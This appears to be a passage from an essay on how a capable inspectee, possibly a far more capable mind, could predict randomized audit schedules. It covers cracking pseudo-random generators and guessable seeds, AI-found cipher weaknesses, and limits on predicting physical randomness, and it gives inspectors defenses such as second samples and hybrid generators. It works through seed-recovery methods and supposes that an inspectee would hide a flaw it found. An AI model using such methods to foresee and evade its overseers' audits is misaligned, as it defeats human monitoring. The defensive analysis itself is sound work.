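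odds of prediction after the audits = odds before × P(clean record if it predicts) / P(clean record if it complies)

An inspectee that perfectly predicts inspections has as clean a record as one that always complies. If audits raise no false alarms, each has a clean record with probability 1, so seeing a clean record does not change the odds between the two.

Suppose an inspector initially thinks an inspectee has a 90% chance of complying, a 9% chance of violating on a random fifth of days, and a 1% chance of foreseeing every audit and violating on a fifth of the remaining days. Twenty audits then find nothing. An ordinary violator had only a 1.2% chance of escaping them all, so the inspector can nearly rule one out. But the inspectee is still 90 times as likely to be complying as to be predicting the audits, and that ratio would be the same after two thousand clean audits. If the inspectee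 is violating, the chance that it is a predictor has risen from 10% to 91%.

An inspectee that predicts audits imperfectly, such as the one with the 80% signal, is sometimes caught, which makes its record look more ordinary. But it violates less often in audited periods than in unaudited ones, and that difference is the evidence of prediction. If the inspectee cannot foresee the draw, the two rates should match apart from chance, however often it violates. The inspector's own audits measure only the rate in audited periods.

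### Measuring the unaudited cases

An independent measure can supply the rate among unaudited cases, as the satellite did for Zou. It need not be very accurate. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 a.m. and measures pollution in the whole column of air above a square 10 kilometres wide, whereas a ground monitor averages pollution at one spot over 24 hours. The comparison still works if the satellite's errors are the same on monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite shows no gap around monitors that run every day, which is good evidence that its errors are the same.

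The check also assumes that the inspectee does not adapt to the second measure. A factory that knew the satellite's timetable could do its dirtiest work when the satellite was not measuring. Detecting rare violations takes many measurements. If a predictor violates on 1% of unaudited days, the inspector must measure about 300 of those days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

Measurements that the inspectee controls are much less useful. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021; journal version 2026) examined whether local governments switch off their air monitors when they expect bad air. The study compared the timing of shutdowns with the pollution alerts that the same governments issued from their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 US monitors, it found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

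Hiring an outside operator may not be enough. In China, separate firms run cities' monitoring stations, and the 2026 conference paper *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines those firms' contracts with the cities they monitor. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed such a contract, as one would expect if the contracts bought favourable readings.

### A second secret sample

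Where no outside measure exists, the inspector can draw a second, smaller set of audits from a separate source of randomness. An inspectee that has predicted the main schedule believes every other day is safe, and some of the second audits will fall on those days. The table shows the chance that 20 audits of each kind find nothing. In it, violators with foresight violate on a fifth of the days they consider safe, and those without foresight violate on a fifth of all days.

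| Inspectee | 20 main audits all clean | 20 second-sample audits all clean |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 100% | 100% |
| Violates without foresight | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Foresees the main schedule only | 100% | 1.2% |
| Foresees both schedules | 100% | 100% |

A violation in the second sample is most informative when the main audits have found none. In the earlier example, one violation in the second sample after 20 clean main audits would rule out compliance and leave a 91% chance that the inspectee had foreseen the main schedule. The inspector would then have good reason to replace its source of randomness.

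The second sample can be small. If a predictor violates on every day without a main audit, and the second sample covers 2% of those days, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching it within about 150 such days. But a 2% audit rate is below the 10% threshold of the basic game, so the predictor would still profit on average. To deter it, the inspector would have to raise the loss from a detected violation from 90 to 490.

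Both samples have to be random for the comparison to be valid. In India, the visits the regulator chose found more extreme violators than the random visits did, even though nobody had predicted either kind. The two sets of audits also have to be equally thorough. In Maricopa County, Makofske addressed this by focusing on the five rules that staff had to demonstrate in both formats.

The check fails completely if the inspectee can foresee the second draw too. If both schedules are computed from the same seed, anyone who recovers it can predict both. Separate seeds do not help much if the same clerk books the cars for both sets of visits, because the bookings can reveal both schedules.

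## Could a more capable mind compute a pseudo-random schedule?

An inspector who must often decide whether to audit usually uses a pseudo-random number generator and audits whenever the next number falls below a cutoff. For an audit rate of 20%, the cutoff is a fifth of the way up the generator's range.

Most programmers use one of a few published generators, and a capable inspectee can try them all. How hard it is to recover the seed depends on the generator, how the inspector chose the seed, and how many audit decisions the inspectee has seen.

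### Generators that simple algebra can break

The simplest common type is the linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m:

next x = (a·x + c) mod m

Suppose an inspector numbers 31 sites from 0 to 30 and uses such a generator to pick one each week. By comparing notes, the site managers learn that the first five picks were 7, 27, 19, 16 and 11. They do not know a or c, but they can guess that m is 31 because there are 31 sites. Subtracting each pick from the next removes c and leaves steps of 20, −8, −3 and −5. Apart from multiples of 31, each step is a times the step before, so 20a and −8 must differ by a multiple of 31. The only multiplier below 31 that fits is 12, which gives 240 + 8 = 248 = 8 × 31. The managers can then find c from the first two picks. It is 5, because 12 × 7 + 5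 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 31. The next pick will be 13, the remainder when 12 × 11 + 5 = 137 is divided by 31.

Three picks are enough to find both constants, and the fourth and fifth confirm them. The managers could also have worked out the modulus, m. For any three steps in a row, the product of the outer two minus the square of the middle one is a multiple of m. The last three steps give (−8)(−5) − (−3)² = 31.

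The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python, R and several other languages, is much larger. Its state consists of 624 words of 32 bits each, and its sequence repeats only after 2^19,937 − 1 outputs. As Li and Zeng (2025) describe in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, the generator combines three stored words into a new one, then scrambles the new word in four steps and outputs the result. Each scrambling step leaves part of the word unchanged, and that part is enough to undo the change to the rest. A full output therefore reveals one stored word. After 624 outputs in a row, an observer knows the whole state and can compute every later output.

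Yes-or-no audit decisions reveal far less than full Twister outputs. At a 20% audit rate, an audit gives the observer 2.32 bits of information (−log₂ 0.2) and a slot without an audit gives 0.32 bits (−log₂ 0.8). The average, which is the Shannon entropy of the decision, is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.722 bits per slot. This is larger than the min-entropy, which depends only on the best guess. A full Twister output gives 32 bits, about 44 times the average for an audit decision.

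An observer would need at least 27,600 decisions to determine the 19,937 bits that matter in the Twister's state. Every step in the Twister is linear, so each known output bit gives one linear equation in the bits of the state. The observer learns from each audit that the top two bits of the output are both 0, because the cutoff lies below a quarter of the range. A thousand decisions include about 200 audits and so yield about 400 equations, which means this practical method takes about 50,000 decisions. An inspectee that learns of one decision a day would need 137 years to collect enough, but little more than an hour if the inspector screens a million transactions a day and the inspectee learns of every decision.

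### Learning the pattern from examples

People worked out the mathematics behind these attacks separately for each generator. A capable predictor might instead learn the pattern from enough examples. Researchers at the University of Maryland have tested this with transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained small transformers to predict the output of linear congruential generators, then tested them on multipliers and increments that had not appeared in training. With a fixed modulus, the networks succeeded for moduli up to 2^32, about 4.3 billion. With unfamiliar moduli, they succeeded up to 2^16, or 65,536, and only if they had at least three layers.

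The researchers also worked out how the networks made their predictions. When m is a power of two, the last binary digit of the output repeats every 2 steps, the one before it every 4, the next every 8, and so on. The networks learned to look back by a power of two and copy the digits that had completed a cycle, so their accuracy jumped at positions that were powers of two.

Permuted congruential generators scramble the output with shifts and rotations to hide such cycles. NumPy, a widely used package for scientific computing, uses one by default. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on versions with moduli (m) from 2^14 to 2^22. A network needed about ½√m outputs to reach 90% accuracy, which is 128 at a modulus of 2^16 and 1,024 at 2^22. For moduli of 2^20 and above, training failed within the limit of 75,000 steps unless it started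 from a network that had already learned a smaller modulus.

One of their tests resembles an audit schedule. They showed the network only the top bit of each number from a plain congruential generator with a modulus of 2^16. By the 256th bit, the network was predicting with 95% accuracy. A weak generator can therefore remain unsafe even if the inspectee sees only whether each audit happened.

NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2^128. If the ½√m rule held at that size, a network would need about 9 quintillion outputs. But in 2020, Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues exploited the full-size generator's known multiplier to recover its hidden state from only 64 outputs, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. Li and Zeng proved that a transformer with seventeen layers can reproduce the Twister algorithm step by step. They also trained a network to near-perfect accuracy, but measured that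 accuracy on its training data. Learning from examples has so far been the weaker approach, so a more capable inspectee would probably identify the generator and run the algebraic attack.

### Guessable seeds

A strong generator doesn't help if the inspectee can guess the seed. Many programs take the seed from the computer's clock, so an inspectee that knows the date the inspector ran the program has only 86,400 seeds to try, one for each second of that day. It computes the schedule for each seed and discards the seeds whose schedules don't match the audits it has seen. The table gives the number of observed slots typically needed to rule out all but one seed at an audit rate of 20%.

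| Seed | Possible values | Observed slots needed | Time to test them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day in seconds | 86,400 | 23 | 0.1 seconds |
| Time of day in milliseconds | 86.4 million | 37 | 86 seconds |
| Random 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 45 | 72 minutes |
| Random 128-bit number | 3.4 × 10^38 | 178 | 10^25 years |
| Random 256-bit number | 1.2 × 10^77 | 355 | 4 × 10^63 years |

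Programs often fill the whole state of the Mersenne Twister from a single 32-bit seed. The inspectee then needs 45 decisions, not 27,600.

Professionals have made this mistake too. In 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found that Netscape's web browser derived its encryption keys from the time of day and two process numbers, which an eavesdropper could often narrow down enough to search. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to the Debian operating system left its cryptographic software with only about 32,768 possible seeds for a given type of machine and key, although the algorithms that used those seeds were sound.

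### What makes a generator cryptographic

Statistical tests do not show whether a generator is safe. Tao and Barkeshli note that permuted congruential generators can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of such tests, with a state of only 49 bits, which is small enough to search.

Cryptographers use a stricter standard, the next-bit test, which Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982. A generator passes if no feasible computation can predict the next bit from the output so far with a probability noticeably above one half. A computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Also in 1982, Andrew Yao proved that a generator that passes this test passes every feasible test. If an inspectee could feasibly pick out days on which the chance of an audit was well below the announced 20%, its method would be a test that the generator fails.

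Nobody can try every feasible computation, so cryptographers argue by reduction. They suppose that a successful predictor exists and show how to use it in a program that solves some problem believed to be hard. If the problem is hard, no such predictor exists. The generator of Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub is backed by an argument of this kind. Its owner multiplies two large secret primes to get N, repeatedly squares a starting number, keeping only the remainder after division by N, and releases the last bit of each remainder. Anyone who could predict those bits could also find the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

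Most generators in use are faster but rest on a less tidy assumption. One standard design uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that uses a secret key to turn one 128-bit block into another. The generator takes its seed as the key and outputs the encrypted values of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here too there is a reduction, because any method of predicting the output could also be used to tell AES apart from a completely random shuffling of blocks, except for an error of about 1 in 10^33 over 1,000 blocks. Other designs use a hash function, which scrambles an input of any length into a short fixed-length value.

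No proof links AES or the standard hash functions to a famous hard problem. The evidence for their security is that skilled people have tried to break them for decades and failed. The famous problems are not certain to be hard either. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) makes this point about encryption in general. A proof can show that breaking a system would solve a particular mathematical problem, but whether that problem is hard remains an open question.

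### Searching for a 256-bit seed

Suppose the generator has no exploitable weakness, so the inspectee can only try seeds one by one. A 256-bit seed has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all.

A quantum computer would speed up the search for a seed, but not enough to make it practical. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm finds one item among M in about 0.8 × √M steps, or 2.7 × 10^38 steps for a 256-bit seed. The steps must run one after another, so at a billion steps a second the search would take 8 × 10^21 years. Dividing the search among a trillion quantum computers would make it only a million times faster. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better when the only way to learn about a seed is to test it.

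Greater intelligence does not reduce the computation a brute-force search requires. A far more capable mind would have to find a shortcut, meaning structure in the generator that lets it rule out huge numbers of seeds at once. Bennett's theorem does not exclude such shortcuts.

### A short seed cannot fill a long schedule

Every guarantee so far assumes a limit on what the inspectee can feasibly compute. An observer with unlimited computing power would eventually predict the output of any pseudo-random generator, because the seed contains less uncertainty than the schedule appears to.

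A schedule of 1,000 slots with truly random audits at a rate of 20% has 0.722 bits of entropy per slot, or 722 bits in total. A generator with a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 different schedules, so its schedule has no more than 256 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power can list all the possible schedules and rule out those that don't match what it sees. Each slot removes 0.722 bits of uncertainty on average, so only the true seed is left after about 355 slots (256/0.722), give or take twenty depending on how many were audited. The observer then knows the remaining 645 or so slots in advance.

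The observer gains this foresight suddenly. After 300 slots, about 700 billion seeds still fit the record. About a fifth of them call for an audit in the next slot, so the observer knows no more than the announced rate. After 375 slots, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is typically about 1 in 27,000.

Fresh randomness removes this limit, which no generator design can do. An inspector that switched to a new, independent seed every 300 slots would nearly always do so before the unlimited observer could identify the current one. It could also do without a generator. In principle, the whole schedule needs only 722 random bits, or about 90 bytes, and even a wasteful method that uses a fresh 32-bit number for each slot needs 4 kilobytes. An inspector that makes a few thousand decisions a year therefore has little reason to stretch a seed if it has a physical source of randomness that the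 inspectee cannot predict.

### Repeated games with too little randomness

Game theorists have studied the same shortage in players who cannot randomize as much as they would like. In *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (2000), Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada limited the entropy of one player's strategy in a long repeated game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They found the best average result that the limited player can guarantee against an unrestricted opponent. The limited player may do best by randomizing heavily in some rounds and playing predictably in others.

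In the basic inspection game, the threshold audit rate is 10%, and a random draw at that rate uses 0.469 bits. With 256 random bits for 1,000 slots, the inspector can draw at random in about 546 of them. An inspectee with unlimited computing power can predict the other 454, so the inspector has to audit all of those. This raises the average audit rate from 10% to about 51%.

In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), Marco Budinich and Lance Fortnow analysed a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Each player needs n random bits to play n rounds perfectly. They proved that if the players have only (1 − ε)n bits, they can reach only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could still gain up to ε per round by deviating. They also proved that when players can perform only feasible computations, a short seed is enough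 for an equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for nearly all inputs, and cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Jonathan Ullman extended this in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). They showed that in every two-player game of pure conflict that requires randomizing, and in many other games, players need random bits in proportion to the number of rounds, unless cryptographic generators exist and the players' computing power is limited. They also found games in which a constant number of bits is enough for any number of rounds. An inspector whose inspectee profits from every foreseeable gap is in much the same position as a player in a game of pure conflict, although inspection is not strictly such a game, since both sides lose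 when an audit catches a violation.

### What P versus NP would settle

Whether cryptographic generators exist depends partly on whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P.

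The inspectee can check a seed quickly by running the generator and comparing the output with the audits it has seen. If P = NP, it could also find a matching seed in polynomial time. It would ask whether any seed starting with 0 fits the record, set the first bit accordingly, and repeat this for each remaining bit, so a 256-bit seed would take 256 questions. No generator would then pass the next-bit test. The search could still be impractical if the polynomial had a large exponent. If each question took n^20 steps, where n is the seed length in bits, a single question about a 256-bit seed would take 2^160 steps, far beyond any computer.

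A proof that P ≠ NP would not make generators safe, because it would show only that some problems in NP have hard cases. An inspector who draws a seed at random needs nearly every seed to be hard to recover. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, Pessiland, in which many problems are hard even in typical cases but one-way functions do not exist. Results about polynomial time also describe what happens as seeds grow without limit, so they do not determine how many steps it takes to break AES with a 256-bit key.

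A proof that any cryptographic generator exists would also prove P ≠ NP, which is one reason nobody has such a proof. Quanta Magazine's article "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture" described P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026. Scott Aaronson wrote in November that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, but Fortnow, in his December post "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown", did not expect to see one in his lifetime.

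### AI attacks on ciphers in July 2026

Without a proof, confidence in a generator depends on how well its components have withstood attack, and in 2026 AI systems began attacking them too. On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published two results from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that each cost about $100,000 in computing.

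One attack was on HAWK, a candidate method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical object behind the scheme, which halved the effective key length. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. No audit generator depends on HAWK.

The attack on AES is more relevant here. AES-128 scrambles each block in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left. The model improved the best previous attack of this kind on 7 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. Earlier attacks had to try all 256 values of one unknown quantity, and the model found a way to fingerprint intermediate results that does not depend on that quantity.

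The attack still needs the encryptions of 2^105 blocks, each chosen by the attacker, and the full cipher has three more rounds than the version attacked. An inspectee watching an audit schedule cannot choose what the inspector encrypts, and each decision reveals less than one bit of information about a 128-bit block. If the inspectee had seen a decision every second since the beginning of the universe, it would have seen fewer than 2^59 decisions.

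Anthropic also reported a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and one on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. The model improved attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash function SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. Linux generates its random numbers with a close relative of Salsa20.

Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, welcomed these results but did not expect language models to break AES or the hash functions SHA-3 and BLAKE3, the last of which he helped design. These algorithms are symmetric, meaning they use either one shared secret key or no key. Public-key systems instead pair a public key with a secret one and rely on a mathematical problem to stop others from deriving the secret key from the public one. Aumasson builds on an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who likened designing a symmetric cipher to driving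 a tractor into quicksand and then covering it with cement. The designers pile up simple operations until no structure is left for even a brilliant mathematician to work with.

BLAKE3, for instance, is a long series of additions, bit rotations and exclusive-or operations. Addition and exclusive-or each disrupt the patterns that would make the other easy to analyse. Aumasson adds that the ways of combining such components into a generator are secure, that nearly all attacks are variations on one well-explored technique, and that finding new attacks takes laborious experiments. Researchers have spent thousands of hours attacking these designs, mostly without success.

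The point about experiments already looks weak, since Claude designed and ran its own experiments in the AES work almost without help. The record of failed attacks is also less reassuring than it was. Anthropic says that language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed in one year. Aumasson finds it significant that Mythos did not find a stronger attack on AES, but that search lasted about a week, and the first runs stopped on the grounds that AES was too well studied. Green's argument holds up better because it doesn't depend on who is looking for an attack. It also implies that public-key systems are at greater risk, because they need mathematical structure to work.

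### What governments and companies disclosed in December

The news at the end of 2026 did concern public-key systems, and it came in two parts that are easy to confuse.

On 30 November Anthropic released results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, rely on lattice problems for their security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose both to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a review by outside cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier. They explain that the new algorithm runs only on a quantum computer and, at the sizes in use, needs vastly more computation than known attacks. It matters because, if designers enlarged the standards in a certain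 way, the computation needed to break them would grow much more slowly than people had thought.

*Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson's point that the computation required grows slowly with the degree but exponentially with a power of the rank. The practical danger depends on whether someone can reduce the growth with rank. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. Even so, Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

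The other disclosure came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It revealed that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but its press release did not name them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

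On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, not the software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies are withholding their methods, and both plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by mid-2027. Writing on 6 December in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is close.

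None of these official statements identifies the broken mathematics. The leading suspicion is that it involves elliptic curves, which many public-key systems use because they allow short keys. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred this from a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. The list includes elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and omits RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring. Valsorda concluded that curves with 256-bit keys, such as the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without better quantum computers.

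Hurst is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, records that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 "was broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word in their own sense. They call an attack that takes 2^100 steps instead of the expected 2^128 a break, although nobody could carry it out.

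SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also infers from the treatment of RSA that AI systems have probably made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda's interpretation fits the evidence best so far, but it is unconfirmed, and Schneier's report relies on one unnamed source.

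### Where this leaves AES and hash functions

None of the disclosures reports an attack on full AES or on the current standard hash functions, SHA-2 and SHA-3. The closest is July's attack on seven rounds of AES-128. The December statements do not mention either kind of algorithm, so they do not formally rule out an attack on either.

Indirect evidence suggests that both are sound. The NSA's list contains only public-key algorithms. The agency also told operators to adopt its current approved algorithms, which use AES with 256-bit keys for encryption and SHA-2 for hashing. It would be odd for the agency to move the country's most sensitive systems to algorithms it knew were failing. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, depends only on hash functions, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA use SHA-3 internally. A serious weakness in those functions would be hard to reconcile with the companies'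 statement that the post-quantum standards are unaffected.

This changes which generators look safest. The security of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator has been reduced to the difficulty of factoring, and that of some others to problems on elliptic curves, but AI systems have been finding weaknesses in problems with this kind of structure. An inspector is probably better off with AES-256 or a standard hash function, even though neither has a comparable proof. Dual_EC_DRBG, an elliptic-curve generator, is a poor choice for other reasons too, including a probable planted weakness. Public randomness beacons that sign their output with elliptic curves may also need replacing.

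An inspector's pseudo-random generator has to stay secure only until the inspector retires the seed. Secret messages often need protection for longer, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read years from now. Stored audit records are much less useful, because an inspectee that recovers a seed in 2030 cannot go back and commit a violation in 2026.

But the inspectee may be able to do more than public knowledge suggests. The weaknesses announced in December had always existed, and people at two companies knew of them before most users did. A far more capable inspectee might be the first to find a flaw in AES, and it would have a strong reason to keep the flaw secret.

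An inspector can guard against this with little effort. CIRG recommends hybrid systems that combine methods with different mathematical foundations, and the same approach works for schedules. The inspector runs one generator based on AES and another based on a hash function, each with its own random seed, and combines their outputs bit by bit with exclusive-or. The schedule then stays unpredictable as long as either generator does. If the inspector also mixes in fresh bits from a physical source, an inspectee that has broken both generators still has to predict the physical source.

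## Could it predict dice, electronic noise or quantum measurements?

A physical source of randomness has no seed to find, so an inspectee that wants to predict it has to measure the device and work out what it will do next. Gamblers have done this with roulette wheels. Nobody knows how to do it with electronic noise, though no test of a noise generator's output can prove that prediction is impossible. Some quantum experiments do allow such a proof, under a few assumptions.

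### Coins and roulette wheels

A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws. If it makes 20 full turns before someone catches it, it shows 40 faces in succession, and an observer who can work out the total rotation to within 1% will usually call it correctly. The toss seems random because nobody launches a coin exactly the same way twice.

Seeing which side of a coin starts on top helps slightly in predicting how it will land. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a model of coin tosses by human hands. Most people make the coin wobble, and a wobbling coin spends a little more of its flight with the starting side up. After measuring the wobble with high-speed video and ribbons attached to coins, they predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time.

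*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction with 350,757 tosses, nearly all filmed, by 48 people. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time and showed no preference for heads or tails. Some people had no bias, while the most biased reached 60.1% over 2,800 tosses. The bias faded as people tossed more coins, perhaps because practice reduces the wobble.

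Suppose an inspector tosses three coins and audits if all three land heads. The audit rate is 12.5%, above the 10% threshold of the basic game. An inspectee that sees all three coins start with tails up lowers its estimate of the chance of an audit to 11.9% if the tosser is average, so it still complies. If the tosser is the most biased one in the study, the estimate falls to 6.4% and violating becomes the better choice. The inspector can prevent this by hiding the coins or choosing their starting sides at random.

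Roulette gives an observer more to measure, because casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the croupier has launched the ball. The ball circles the rim of the bowl and slows at a nearly constant rate. It leaves the rim when its angular speed drops to

√((g/r) · tan α)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the radius of the rim and α is the slope of the track. On a level table this speed is the same on every spin. A gambler who times a few laps can therefore calculate when the ball will drop and which part of the wheel will be underneath. The bounces that follow are much harder to predict.

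In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) tried to predict where the ball would land on a casino-grade wheel. Timing the laps by hand, they predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. Bets at that success rate would make an average profit of 18%, whereas random bets lose 2.7%. However, 22 spins are too few to rule out luck. They then mounted a camera above the wheel and recorded 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain, but how often it landed in most other pockets did not clearly differ from chance.

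Others have tried to predict roulette for money. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who worked with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, claimed that a pocket-sized computer gave him an expected return of 44% on slightly tilted wheels. In the late 1970s a group of physicists took a computer hidden in a shoe to Las Vegas casinos. In 2004 three gamblers won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently using a laser scanner and mobile phones. The police arrested them, but they had broken no law and kept the money.

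If the inspected party could predict audits with a method that is right in 13 cases out of 22, the audit rate needed for deterrence would rise from 10% to about 14%. Small and Tse expect that casinos could remove the gambler's advantage with minor changes to the wheel's friction, its level or the croupier's throw. Refusing bets once the ball is moving would also work, because the gambler could not measure the ball's motion before betting.

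### How far ahead prediction can reach

Better instruments extend a prediction less than one might expect when the system is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If an error multiplies by k at every step, an initial error d grows to size D after

n = log(D/d) / log k steps.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), published by the research group AI Impacts, applies this to a superintelligence. It considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Suppose the disks have radius R and are at least L apart, and two possible paths of the ball are a tiny distance d apart when it hits a disk. Because the disk is curved, the paths strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R, and the reflection doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the paths are at least 2L·d/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, a tiny error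 in the ball's predicted position grows at least fivefold at each bounce.

The table shows how many bounces it takes for the error to reach 2 cm, at which point the observer can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

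Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely makes only about four more bounces predictable. Heninger argues that no intelligence can predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as having unlimited computing power but being bound by physical law, so a limit of this kind would also apply to any weaker mind.

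Twelve bounces is too low for an absolute limit. Heninger relies on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which knowing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But the effect shrinks with mass. For an 80-gram steel ball, it would allow a precision of about 10^−17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom, which would extend the prediction to about 22 bounces. Heat makes the surfaces of the ball and disks vibrate, which would probably make the path unpredictable sooner. The limit is therefore a few dozen bounces at most, even for a more intelligent predictor.

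Some readers objected that the limits chaos places on prediction matter less than they seem to. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that an agent able to control outcomes has less need to forecast them. Heninger's own example supports this, since professional pinball players score by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it, and they avoid the chaotic part of the table. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

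The physics still holds despite these objections. If an inspector uses a chaotic device to choose audits, the inspectee cannot calculate the choices in advance, but may tamper with the device or find out the result some other way.

The limit on prediction also runs from the last measurement, not the launch. An observer who measures the ball again after eight bounces can predict several more. An inspector who uses a chaotic device should therefore keep it out of sight until it has run well past the point where any earlier measurement would help predict the result.

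### Electronic noise

Many hardware generators amplify electronic noise, such as the tiny voltage changes that heat causes in a resistor, and convert it into bits. The noise comes from an enormous number of electrons jostling.

Predicting such motion from a snapshot looks hopeless. The online essay *The Structure of Opacity* recounts the physicist Michael Berry's argument that a prediction of how molecules move in a box of gas fails after about fifty collisions if it leaves out the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. A molecule in ordinary air collides fifty times in about ten nanoseconds. Electrons in a wire scatter much more often, so even a perfect snapshot would probably be out of date before anyone could use it.

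But this argument concerns what an observer can measure in practice. Classical physics treats the noise as fully determined. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a basic weakness of classical generators, because an adversary could in principle predict the output from microscopic detail. Electrons are quantum particles, so some of the noise is presumably unpredictable even in principle, but the output doesn't show how much.

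An inspectee is more likely to predict electronic noise by exploiting flaws in the circuit than by tracking its electrons. If the amplifier picks up a hum from the power supply, for example, anyone who knows the timing of the hum can guess some bits better than chance. The designer uses a model of the parts to estimate how much real randomness the circuit produces. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) points out that users have to trust that model.

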